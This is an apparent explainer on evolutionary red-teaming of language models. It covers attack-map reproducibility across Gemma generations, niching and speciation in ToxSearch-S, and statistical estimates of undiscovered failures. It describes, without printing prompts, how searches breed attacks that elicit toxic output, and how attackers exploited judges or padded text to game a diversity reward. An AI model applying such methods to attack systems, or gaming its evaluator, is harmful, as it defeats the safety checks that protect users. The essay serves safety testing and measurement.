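A map is useful for deciding what to fix only if another run of the search would produce roughly the same one. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran the search three times on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. The new grid has 288 cells, from six strategies, six encodings and eight harm-category bins. The study lists only seven categories, so unless the eighth bin had some other use, 36 cells could never be filled, which would limit coverage to 87.5%.

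The first version of the study, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026), counted every non-refusal as a success. The November 2026 revision also requires the response to be harmful.

| Target | Not refused | Not refused and harmful | Standard deviation of harmful rate over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 59.4% | 21.3% | 3.7 points |
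| Gemma 2 | 45.5% | 19.0% | 10.6 points |
| Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 33.7% | 1.3 points |
| Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 12.3% | 4.2 points |

The new definition cut the success rates by half or more but left the order of the models unchanged. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher harmful rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but with three runs per model, this is weak statistical evidence. There are 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the results completely, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.10. The first version reported a p-value of 0.030 for Gemma 2 against Gemma 3, which Mitra traced to an error in the program.

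The details of the maps were much less consistent across runs. For copyright violations on Gemma 4, the three runs had success rates of 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, or 1, 25 and 1 of the 36 strategy-encoding pairs. Someone who ran the search only once could have concluded that Gemma 4 was either nearly immune to copyright attacks or highly vulnerable to them. For cybercrime on Gemma 2, the rates were 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0%.

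The map also depends on where the prompts came from. Mitra took the archives evolved against the other three generations, replayed them on Gemma 3, and compared the cells in which they succeeded. For any two archives, both succeeded in only 20–35% of the cells where at least one did.

Munshi and colleagues ran shorter searches of 3,000 queries three times on each of five other models, all now dated. The number of failing cells varied little between runs for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95, with a standard deviation of 1.7) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (85, with 1.2), but widely for Mistral Large 3 (146, with 77) and Llama 4 Maverick (128, with 84), so the order of those last two means little. Even where the count was stable, the same cells may not have failed each time. By the same measure of overlap, the maps of different models shared 48–69% of their cells. Without the equivalent figure for two runs on one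 model, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from chance.

Changing the judge can also change the map. Rainbow Teaming's researchers recall in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the search sometimes exploited its evaluator, which filled the archive with prompts that didn't work. In the Gemma study, a larger model reviewed 52 high-scoring responses and confirmed 34 (74%) of the 46 that the original judge had called harmful. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15 for these verdicts, partly because the original judge had called nearly all the responses in the sample harmful, so the two would often have agreed by chance. The judges agreed 96% of the time on whether a response was a refusal. A map of where a model refuses would therefore probably change less under a different judge than a map of where it responds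 harmfully.

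## Fitness sharing and species: the ToxSearch-S experiments

A grid keeps a search varied only along the features someone chose for it. Niching methods need no grid, only a way to measure how similar two candidates are. They treat similar candidates as one niche and limit how much of the population that niche can take over. ToxSearch-S, a red-teaming program from 2026, does this by dividing its prompts into species. Fitness sharing, the best-known niching method, changes the candidates' scores instead.

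### Dividing a score among near-copies

Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, credit the idea to John Holland and its improvement to Goldberg and Richardson, who published their method in 1987. The method divides each candidate's score by a count of the similar candidates in the population:

shared fitness of x = f(x) / [sh(x, y₁) + … + sh(x, yₙ)]

Here f(x) is the ordinary score, and y₁ to yₙ are all the candidates in the population, including x itself. The sharing function sh measures similarity:

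sh(x, y) = 1 − (d(x, y)/σ)^α if d(x, y) is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance between two candidates, and σ is the radius beyond which they no longer affect each other. The constant α is usually 1. In that case, an identical candidate adds 1 to the count, a candidate half a radius away adds 0.5, and one outside the radius adds nothing.

Suppose a population has five identical prompts that score 0.9, and one prompt outside their radius that scores 0.5. Each of the five has a count of 5, so its shared fitness is 0.9/5 = 0.18. The lone prompt has a count of 1, so it keeps its score of 0.5 and now ranks first instead of last.

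The result depends on the radius. With a larger radius, the lone prompt might be only half a radius away from the other five. Its count would be 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 and its shared fitness 0.14. The other five would have 0.16 each, so the lone prompt would again rank last. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the need to choose a radius the method's major flaw, because choosing it requires knowing in advance how far apart the good solutions are. Using one radius everywhere also assumes that the good solutions are about equally far apart.

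Fitness sharing tends to fill niches in proportion to their scores. If nine prompts in one niche score 0.9 and five in another score 0.5, all fourteen have a shared fitness of 0.1, so selection favors neither niche. The balance between niches therefore depends on the judge's scale. Adding 1 to every score would leave the ranking of the prompts unchanged but move the balance from 9:5 to 19:15.

Fitness sharing does not help a prompt that scores 0, however unusual the prompt is. In the five-bit trap, 11110 has a shared fitness of 0 and remains at the bottom of the ranking.

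How a program picks parents also matters. In Sareni and Krähenbühl's tests with only 900 evaluations, sharing combined with tournament selection failed to keep all the peaks of a simple function. A method that picks parents in close proportion to their shared fitness worked best.

### Crowding, clearing and speciation

Crowding restricts which candidates can replace each other without changing their scores. In De Jong's original version, a child replaces the most similar member of a small random sample, though even that member may not be very similar. In deterministic crowding, a child competes only with the parent it resembles more. If that parent scores 0.5 and the child scores 0.6, the child replaces it, even if every candidate in another niche scores 0.9.

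Clearing keeps the scores of the best few members of each niche and sets the rest to 0. If each niche could have only one winner, one of the five identical prompts would keep its 0.9, the other four would get 0, and the lone prompt would keep its 0.5. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) uses clearing to test self-driving systems.

Speciation divides the population into groups of similar candidates and makes them compete or breed mainly within their groups. NEAT, the algorithm in the maze experiments, uses speciation.

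### When sharing keeps both peaks

Researchers have proved how several of these methods behave on a small problem called TwoMax. The score of an n-bit string is its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger, so the two best solutions are all ones and all zeros. Reaching one of them is easy, because changing a minority bit to the majority value always raises the score, but getting a single population to hold both is difficult.

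The search keeps μ candidates. At each step it copies one at random, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and decides whether the child replaces an existing candidate. The table draws on *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018). "Quickly" means within time that grows like μn log n.

| Method | Chance of finding both peaks quickly |
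|---|---|
| No protection, moderate population | Approaches 0 as strings get longer |
| No exact duplicates, small population | Approaches 0 as strings get longer |
| Deterministic crowding | 1 − 1/2^(μ−1) |
| Probabilistic crowding | Almost 0 |
| Fitness sharing, three or more candidates | 1 |
| Clearing, very large population | 1 |

Forbidding exact duplicates doesn't keep a population diverse, because strings that differ by a bit or two can still take it over. A red-teaming program that removes only identical prompts has the same weakness.

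Under deterministic crowding, each lineage climbs independently, so the search fails only if they all climb the same peak. The chance of success is 50% with two candidates and 99.8% with ten. Under probabilistic crowding, the child instead wins with a probability proportional to its score. A parent scoring 70 beats a child scoring 69 only 50.4% of the time, so selection is nearly random and the search hardly climbs.

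Fitness sharing can still bring candidates to the second peak when they all start on the same slope. Suppose the strings have 100 bits, σ is 50, and distance is the difference in the number of ones. Two candidates have 100 ones, and a third has 90 and produces a child with 80. With all four counted, shared fitness is 29.4 for each of the top two, 26.5 for the parent and 26.7 for the child. The program therefore drops the parent and keeps the child, although the child's score before sharing is ten points lower. A change of ten bits is unlikely in one step, but smaller changes have the same effect. The third candidate's descendants move down the slope until they reach the other slope and climb to the second peak.

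With only two candidates, sharing fails more than half the time. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) also describes failures when a search makes several children at once, as most red-teaming programs do. For example, a population of two might make six children per generation. If both parents have 100 ones, four children are exact copies, and two have 99 ones, then the six perfect strings each have a shared fitness of 12.5628 and the other two each have 12.5635. The two strings with 99 ones therefore survive, and the population loses the peak. Keeping a separate record of the best candidates would avoid that loss.

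These proofs rely on a distance that compares strings by their number of ones, the feature that separates the two peaks. No equivalent is known for prompts. Clearing also works with a less informed distance that compares strings bit by bit, but with one winner per niche, the guarantee is then proven only for populations of at least n²/4, or 2,500 for 100-bit strings.

### The sharing formula and red teaming

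No published red-teaming search appears to use the sharing formula itself, although several, including AgentVigil, use related methods. *BlackDAN* (2024) ranks prompts on two scores, harmfulness and relevance to the harmful question, and uses crowding distance to help decide which survive. In its usual form, crowding distance measures the gaps between candidates' scores, so two unrelated prompts with the same scores would count as crowded.

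*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with its reward for success multiplied by a diversity term. The attacker learned to raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers added a length penalty. Fitness sharing would have the same weakness if it measured distance in text, since padding could move a near-copy outside the radius.

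Evidence that the formula works with language models comes from a different task, in which the models wrote mathematical test problems. *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026) reports that searches with fitness sharing produced problems further from their nearest neighbors than searches without it, especially when GPT-5 nano wrote them. The researchers measured this distance on the same kind of features that the sharing formula used, so the result shows that sharing spreads candidates along the chosen features, but not that it would uncover more kinds of failure in a target model.

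*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) argues for implicit fitness sharing, which needs no distance measure. Candidates compete for limited resources instead. In red teaming, each test request could be worth one point, split equally among the prompts that succeed on it. Five near-copies that succeed on the same three requests would earn 0.6 points each, and the only prompt to succeed on a fourth request would earn 1. Padding would not help a near-copy, but prompts that exploit one weakness on different requests would still get full credit.

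### How far attacks narrow

The most detailed measurements of narrowing in red teaming come from Tava's experiments with reinforcement learning. In two of Tava's first three runs, the attacks first spread out, to 141% and 166% of the untrained attacker's spread, and then narrowed. A test that stopped after two updates would have suggested that training increased variety.

The follow-up experiment gives some evidence that the narrowing was premature. Against a target that kept learning, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7–16% of the attacks during updates 7 to 11, and in 83–88% during updates 21 to 24. Over the last six updates, attacks with that opening worked 62% of the time. The rest still worked 52% of the time, but the attacker had largely stopped using them. If the two groups were separate niches in an evolutionary search, fitness sharing would hold them at about 54% and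 46% of the population.

Slower learning delayed the narrowing but also weakened the attacker. Tava trained one attacker at the full learning rate and another at half that rate, in single runs of 24 updates. The attacker trained at half the rate kept 71% of its original spread, compared with 55% at the full rate, but only 53% of its attacks worked, compared with 84%.

Attacks narrowed sooner against the frozen target than against the one that kept learning, but the difference was small by the end. After 24 updates, attacks kept 52% of their spread against the frozen target and 55% against the learning one. Training the target therefore seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it.

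A count of attack types can also fail to show narrowing. In one of the earlier runs, the attacks became more evenly divided among the types, but the average distance between attacks of the same type on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. A measure of shared three-word sequences hardly changed in any of the follow-up runs. Its values started close to the maximum, so it had little room to show differences.

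### From ToxSearch to ToxSearch-S

ToxSearch is an evolutionary search that breeds prompts to make a target model write toxic text. Shelar and Desell report in *ToxSearch* that early versions with a fixed population size quickly converged on one topic and failed to find toxic responses. They give no figures, but this fits the definition of premature convergence because later versions did find such responses.

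The first remedy was to let the population grow. A prompt counts as elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far, and the program deletes prompts that score 3% of the best or less. If the best score is 0.5, elites need at least 0.35 and prompts at or below 0.015 are deleted. Because the number of elite places is no longer fixed, near-copies of one prompt can't fill them all and push everything else out. But they can still dominate breeding. If 90 of 100 elites are about one topic, a randomly chosen elite has a 90% chance of being about that topic.

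*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) introduced ToxSearch-S, which divides the prompts into species to limit this. The highest-scoring member of each species is its leader, and a new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader. The distance between two prompts is 0.7 times the difference in their meaning plus 0.3 times the difference in how the judge scored their responses on eight attributes, such as insults and threats. If these differences are 0.2 and 0.4, the distance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26, just over the limit of 0.25 for joining.

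Prompts that fit no species go into a reserve pool, where they can later start new species. A species keeps at most its 25 best members. Species merge if their leaders become too similar, and the program stops breeding from a species that has produced no improvement for seven generations.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the prompts and was also the target. Over 50 generations, starting from 100 questions, the search with species reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 without them. The median of the ten highest scores was 0.66, compared with 0.45. Less extreme scores hardly differed, with 95th percentiles of 0.30 and 0.31. The species version also covered more topics.

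These were preliminary results from five runs of each version. The paper also mentions a toxicity score of 1.0, which is inconsistent with a peak of 0.73. The runs had equal numbers of generations but may not have produced equal numbers of prompts, because the number of children depends on how many parents the program picks. The distance between species was on average 1.93 times the distance within them, but some separation was inevitable because the program groups similar prompts and merges similar species.

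### Two similarity measures and two ways of grouping

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, a larger comparison from November 2026, varied how ToxSearch-S groups prompts. It used two similarity measures, both based only on the prompts' text and not on the judge's scores.

The embedding measure uses MiniLM, a small model that converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers. Prompts with similar lists are close together. The entailment measure uses a model trained to predict whether one text implies another. If the model gives a score of 0.90 that the first prompt implies the second and 0.20 that the second implies the first, the average is 0.55 and the distance is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

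Leader-based grouping requires each member to be within a set radius of the leader. Density-based grouping, which uses an algorithm called incremental DBSCAN, also accepts members connected through a chain of nearby prompts. Suppose the radius is 0.10, prompt B is 0.08 from both A and C, and A and C are 0.15 apart. If A is the leader, a leader-based species contains A and B but not C. A density-based species can contain all three, and a longer chain could connect prompts with little in common.

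In ToxSearch-S, species affect only which prompts become parents, so the method is not fitness sharing proper. Every prompt keeps its full score, apart from a 15% penalty for responses that look like refusals. Normally the program picks a species at random and takes two parents from it. Each member of a species of 20 therefore has a quarter of the chance of a member of a species of 5. This resembles dividing each score by the number of similar candidates, except that a low-scoring species is as likely to be picked as a high-scoring one. When progress stalls, the program may instead take one parent from each of three species. If average scores stop rising, it breeds within the best species.

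### The similarity measure decides what a niche is

Shelar and Desell first applied the four combinations, all with a radius of 0.10, to a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. They checked the topics by tracing prompts back to their starting prompts and by using a different embedding model. They also reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand.

| Measure and grouping | Species | Prompts left ungrouped | Largest species' share of grouped prompts | Off-topic members |
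|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader-based | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding, density-based | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Entailment, leader-based | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Entailment, density-based | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

With density-based grouping, switching the similarity measure to entailment raised off-topic membership from 1.7% (39 of 2,358 grouped prompts) to 80.6% (1,549 of 1,921). Entailment put most of the grouped prompts into one huge species of mixed topics, so choosing a parent from one species hardly restricted the choice.

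At this radius, the entailment measure counted fewer pairs as similar than the embedding measure did (0.26% of all pairs, compared with 0.49%), but its links more often joined different topics. Density-based grouping turned those links into chains. Leader-based grouping with the same measure cut the chains, which kept off-topic membership at 6.6%.

The check may have favored the embedding measure somewhat, because it relied partly on another embedding model. Tracing each prompt's ancestry provides more independent evidence, and a gap of almost 79 points is too large for a mild bias to explain.

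### Higher scores and falling diversity

Shelar and Desell then ran a full search with each version, and with the original ToxSearch, which has no species. Every version had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was again both the target and the prompt writer. Fitness was the score an OpenAI moderation model gave each response for illicit content. "Top-50 fitness" is the average fitness of the 50 best prompts in a run.

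| Version | Median number of species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts | Median top-50 fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader-based | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Embedding, density-based | 55 | 21% | 0.80 |
| Entailment, leader-based | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Entailment, density-based | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

Both density-based versions have the highest median, but the evidence that they are better is weak. With the embedding measure, the estimated advantage over leader-based grouping is 0.050, with a 95% interval from −0.113 to 0.215. With the entailment measure, it is 0.156, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.315. Both intervals include zero. The estimates differ from the gaps between the medians in the table, probably because they compare means. The comparison with the search without species has no interval, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.80 is uncertain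 too.

Even if the density-based versions have a real advantage, it may come from keeping more possible parents rather than from how they group prompts. The leader-based versions moved 17–21% of the prompts into an archive from which the program never breeds, either because a prompt had drifted away from its species' leader or because the species was full. The density-based versions had no such archive.

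The diversity of the 50 best prompts fell in every configuration, with or without species. Some decline was almost unavoidable, because the "top 50" after the first 50 evaluations are the starting prompts, which came from four different datasets, and their descendants then gradually replace them. The decline therefore does not prove premature convergence. A successful niching method should at least slow it, but neither way of grouping did so consistently. Compared with leader-based grouping, density-based grouping left the best prompts slightly more varied under the embedding measure and slightly less varied under the entailment measure, but the intervals for both differences include zero.

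The versions differed more clearly in the topics their best prompts covered. The embedding and entailment density-based versions both had a median fitness of 0.80, but they found very different collections of attacks. Among results scoring 0.9 or more, the embedding version had 21 species over 20 topics. The entailment version had 70 ungrouped prompts over only seven topics, and 34 of the 70 came from a single starting prompt about a hacking technique. In the one run the researchers inspected, these were paraphrases.

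The 21 species must come from all ten runs combined, because the median run of that version had only three species whose best member reached even 0.8. No single run is likely to have kept close to 20 topics at this level, and some of the variety probably comes from different runs settling on different topics.

The two counts also use different units. A species counts once however many near-copies it contains, while each ungrouped prompt counts separately. Collapsing the 34 related prompts into one group would make the second collection look less repetitive without changing its contents. The collection would still cover only seven topics, though this figure excludes any topics inside that version's large mixed species.

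### What a species count measures

The version with the most species, 89, did not have the highest fitness or consistently more varied top prompts. The version with a median of two species tied for the highest fitness. The number of species is therefore a poor predictor of quality or diversity.

It also depends heavily on the radius. The next table shows how density-based grouping with the embedding measure divides the same 3,139 prompts at different radii.

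| Radius | Species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 237 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 167 | 14% |
| 0.15 | 83 | 54% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 96% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 100% |

The same prompts can be counted as 237 species or as one, depending on the radius. The embedding measure also produces a dominant species once the radius reaches 0.20, so its good results at 0.10 do not mean that it works well at every radius. The radius is hard to choose here, as it is in fitness sharing.

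A falling species count is therefore ambiguous evidence of premature convergence. The prompts may have become near-copies, or a few new prompts may have linked two groups that are still quite different. A steady count can also hide convergence, because the members of each species may be growing more alike, as the attacks within each type did in Tava's experiment. Measuring distances within and between species would help distinguish these cases, provided the distance measure differs from the one used to form the species.

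Shelar and Desell recommend reporting fitness, population structure, variety of meaning, and coverage of topics or behaviors together. Their topic counts depend on the 50 starting prompts because the topic labels come from those prompts. A weakness unrelated to the starting prompts would also be easy to miss. They did not test whether different topics produced different kinds of failure.

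## Estimating the failures a search has not found

A search records the failures it finds, but anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about the ones it missed. Software testers face the same problem. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped to certify the security of medical devices. The certification rules did not specify how long to run the fuzzer or how much remaining risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided, mostly from experience.

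*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating software testing as the discovery of species. Each input is a specimen, and the behavior it triggers is its species. Ecologists have formulas for estimating how many species a survey missed. They needed such an estimate even after 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from half a hectare of rainforest. *STADS* tests several of these formulas on fuzzers. In red teaming, a specimen would be a prompt with its response, and the species would be the type of failure. Harmless responses can all count as one additional species.

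### Counting the types that turned up once

The missing mass is the total probability of the failure types not yet seen, under a stated distribution of inputs. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing:

estimated missing mass = f₁/n

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of types that turned up exactly once, called singletons.

Suppose a program draws 2,000 prompts at random from a fixed collection. The target fails on 120 of them, in 30 different ways. Fourteen types of failure appear once, five appear twice, three appear three times and eight appear more often. The estimated missing mass is 14/2,000, so the next prompt has about a 0.7% chance of exposing a new type of failure.

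*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) explains the formula by leaving out one draw at a time. When one of the 2,000 results is left out, its type is missing from the other 1,999 only if the result is a singleton. So 14 of the 2,000 results would have been new discoveries if they had been drawn last. That share is a good estimate of the chance that the next result will be new.

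They prove that the average squared error of the estimate is at most 5/(n − 2), however many types there are and however rare they are. An older result by Herbert Robbins gives a tighter limit of 1/n. For 2,000 draws, Robbins's limit corresponds to a typical error of at most 2.2 percentage points, three times the estimate itself. Ordinary counting noise in 14 singletons would be only about 0.2 points, so the real error is probably much smaller than the limit, which has to cover the worst case. Chebyshev's inequality converts the limit on average squared error into a probability, but it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the missing mass is below 10.7%, which is the 0.7% estimate plus a margin of ten points. Reducing that margin to one point would take 200,000 draws.

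The same counts can be used to estimate roughly how many failure types exist. A formula Böhme borrows from ecology adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of types already seen, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. In the example, this gives 30 + 196/10, or about 50 types in total. A related formula predicts that another 2,000 draws would find about ten of the 20 unseen types and reduce the missing mass to 0.34%.

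Predictions become unreliable when they look too far ahead. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates how much a search could ever discover from how much it will discover in a given number of further draws. For the second question, the classic Good-Toulmin formula predicts

r·f₁ − r²·f₂ + r³·f₃ − …

new types, where r is the number of further draws divided by the number already made. With 1,000 more draws, r is 0.5 and the example gives 7 − 1.25 + 0.375, or about six new types. With 6,000 more draws, r is 3 and the powers become huge. A type that turned up three times adds 27 to the prediction, and a type that turned up four times subtracts 81, so a single extra sighting can change the answer by 108. Other formulas can look somewhat further ahead, up to a multiple of the original sample that grows with its logarithm. Beyond that, Eriksson has to assume that rare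 types follow a power law.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

If the target never fails, there are no singleton failures and the Good-Turing estimate is zero, but the risk may still be above zero. It is better to estimate how high the failure rate could be before seeing no failures would be surprising.

If a share p of prompts cause a failure, the probability that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 2,000 prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. Over ten million uses, a rate of 0.15% would mean 15,000 failures. To be equally confident that the expected number is below one failure in ten million uses, we would need to test about 30 million prompts without a failure.

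In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) apply the rule of three to attacks instead of prompts. In July 2026, they tested four models from different developers on 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject area. No attack was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, both since superseded. Because none of the 1,000 random combinations was universal against these two models, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of universal attacks among all such combinations.

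Timm and colleagues express a limit of this kind in dollars. They write that if a universal attack exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker would need to spend at least $14,200 to find one. However, their calculation gives a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. When each attempt has the same small chance of success, about one attacker in ten succeeds within a tenth of the average number of attempts. The figure also covers only fixed combinations of 67 techniques. The tests did not include attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as evolutionary search.

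### Four assumptions

Both estimates assume independent draws from a distribution that stays the same throughout the test. Böhme distinguishes programs that behave randomly, which the statistics can handle, from programs whose state changes between tests. A language model that starts each conversation afresh belongs to the first group, while one that remembers earlier conversations, or that its developer updates partway through the test, belongs to the second.

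The distribution also limits what the estimate covers. Böhme gives the example of a phone app that fails only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, its estimate doesn't include that failure. Likewise, an estimate from a program that writes only English text doesn't include failures caused by images.

A third assumption is that the judge recognizes failures. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses and found, after a second review of the disagreements, that it had missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. At that miss rate, zero reported failures in 2,000 draws would support a limit of about 0.20% rather than 0.15%. But this correction may not carry over to the most robust models. All 246 confirmed harmful responses in the comparison came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and none came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the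 judge's miss rate on those last two models is unknown.

False positives distort the estimate in the other direction. The same judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses. At that rate, 2,000 harmless responses would produce about 46 false failures. If many of them looked like new types, they would outnumber the 14 real singletons.

Finally, people must agree on when two failures are the same type. If each of the 120 failures in the example counted as its own type, all 120 would be singletons and the estimated missing mass would be 6%. If they all fell into three broad types, each seen many times, the estimate would be zero. The ToxSearch-S experiments had the same difficulty, since the similarity measure determined what counted as a niche.

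### How evolution breaks the first two

An evolutionary search does not make independent draws, because each child is a modified copy of a parent. Suppose the program in the example now breeds from its 14 singletons, and each has ten children that fail in the same way as their parent. The number of draws rises to 2,140, and every failure type found so far has now appeared at least twice. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 0.7% to zero, although the new draws provide no information about the failures the search had not yet found.

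The distribution also changes during the search. In the five-bit trap, a program that has only 00000 and changes one bit at a time has no chance of producing 11111 next. Once 11110 is in the population and the program chooses it as a parent, the chance is one in five. The early record contains no sign of this increase. Inherited credit can make the change larger, because it directs more breeding to ancestors whose descendants have succeeded.

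Fuzzing researchers call this problem adaptive bias. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, define it as the difference in how many new program elements a guided and an unguided fuzzer discover with their next input. If the guided fuzzer's next input reaches three new elements and the unguided fuzzer's reaches one, the bias at that step is two.

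*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the true risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the true risk reaches that level. The paper also introduced two kinds of estimator that account for adaptive bias. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this error for evolutionary red teaming.

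Premature convergence creates a different problem. Once a population consists of near-copies, the search has little chance of finding anything new, so a low estimate would be correct for that search's next prompt. But a different search, or an ordinary user, could still find many other failures.

### Three ways around the problem

One proposal is to wait until feedback no longer helps the search much. Some researchers suggest that this has happened when the number of singletons equals the number of types seen exactly twice. If all types are equally likely, the singletons are provably at least as numerous as the undiscovered types from then on. Attanayake and colleagues have published a plan to test the rule on real programs and on artificial ones where the right answer is known, but have not yet reported results.

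The rule can fail badly when some failures are much rarer than others. Suppose there are 100 common failure types, each with an expected count of two so far, and 1,000 types so rare that none has appeared. About 27 types will have appeared once and about 27 twice, so the rule is satisfied even though about 1,014 types remain undiscovered.

Keeping the search and the estimate separate is safer. After an evolutionary search ends, the testers can draw a new random sample of prompts from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results to choose later prompts, and apply the formulas only to that sample. The distribution could be a collection of real users' prompts or the output of a prompt-writing program whose settings no longer change.

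Testers can also treat an entire search as a single draw. If a program runs 20 times with fresh random choices and no communication between runs, the runs are independent even though the prompts within each run are not. Eriksson similarly argues that it is more plausible to treat days as independent than individual butterflies, because butterflies caught on the same day are related.

This method requires a formula for draws that each contain several types. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that the ordinary Good-Turing formula can fail for such draws. In their example, the 100th test of a program enters a part of the code that no earlier test had reached, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021. The formula then gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton, which is three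 of the 100, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, the typical error of their method was one-fifth of the ordinary formula's.

Suppose 6 of the 20 searches each found at least one failure type that no other search found. The estimated chance that another search would find a new failure type is then 6/20, or 30%. This estimate is rough because there are only 20 searches, and it applies only to further searches by the same program with the same starting prompts and budget. But it does not require the prompts within a search to be independent.

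### Drawing from real users

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing formula to reports from people testing software before its release. It treats each report as a draw from the population of users. The formula is the same as for fuzzing, but the result is more useful because it estimates how often users, rather than a fuzzer, will encounter an undiscovered defect.

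They call the estimate an upper bound because it treats every singleton as if it came from an endless supply of unseen defects. Some singletons are really ordinary defects that happened to turn up only once, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. However, it can still be too low in an individual sample. They tested it on an artificial population of 20 equally common defects:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
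|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 or 50 reports, the "upper bound" was below the true value in more than 40% of samples. A developer who needs a limit that holds with 95% confidence must add a margin, such as the one from Chebyshev's inequality.

The method also needs records of actual encounters, because a list with one entry per defect would make every defect a singleton. The estimate applies only to the current version of the software. A defect can hide others by stopping users before they reach them. The estimate covers these hidden defects while the first one remains in place, but repairing that defect makes the others reachable, so the developer has to collect new reports. Developers may also need new reports after training a language model to refuse known attacks, since Rainbow Teaming still found working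 attacks after such training.

Even a good sample of ordinary users provides little information about a determined attacker. An attacker chooses prompts deliberately and can repeat a rare failure as often as needed once someone has found it.

### When two red teams find the same failures

Capture-recapture estimates how many failures exist from the overlap between the failures two teams find. Ecologists use it by marking animals, releasing them and counting how many marked animals they catch the next time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that software engineers have used the same idea with independent inspectors.

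Suppose team A finds 40 failure types and team B finds 30, including 12 that A also found. B found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B found the same share of all failure types, its 30 are about 30% of the total, so there are about 100. The teams have found 58 different types between them, which leaves about 42 undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that one team finding a failure doesn't change the chance that the other team finds it too. If both teams start from the same prompts and the overlap is 24 instead of 12, the estimated total falls to 40 × 30/24 = 50. The teams have now found 46 types, so only four seem to be missing. But the overlap may be larger only because the teams looked in the same places. This can also happen if both use the same language model to write attacks, since language models tend to repeat the same few variations.

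Agreement between searches can be misleading when they share the same techniques. Timm and colleagues' random and expert attacks both used the same 67 techniques, and their patterns of success across subject areas were very similar for the two vulnerable models, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They conclude that the expert had improved attacks on the same weak points without finding different ones. The agreement can't rule out weaknesses that none of the 67 techniques would expose.

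The estimate can also be too low when the teams are independent, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 easy types, which each team finds with 80% probability, and 150 hard types, which each team finds with 10% probability. On average, each team finds 55 types, and they have 33.5 in common. The estimate is 55 × 55/33.5, or about 90, but the true number is 200.

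Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one team tests privacy and the other tests medical advice, they may find almost none of the same failures, and the estimate becomes enormous. When teams have not divided the work, the estimate is usually best treated as a minimum. It would be more informative if the teams used different starting prompts and attacking models and did not share results.

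### How long an archive takes to fill

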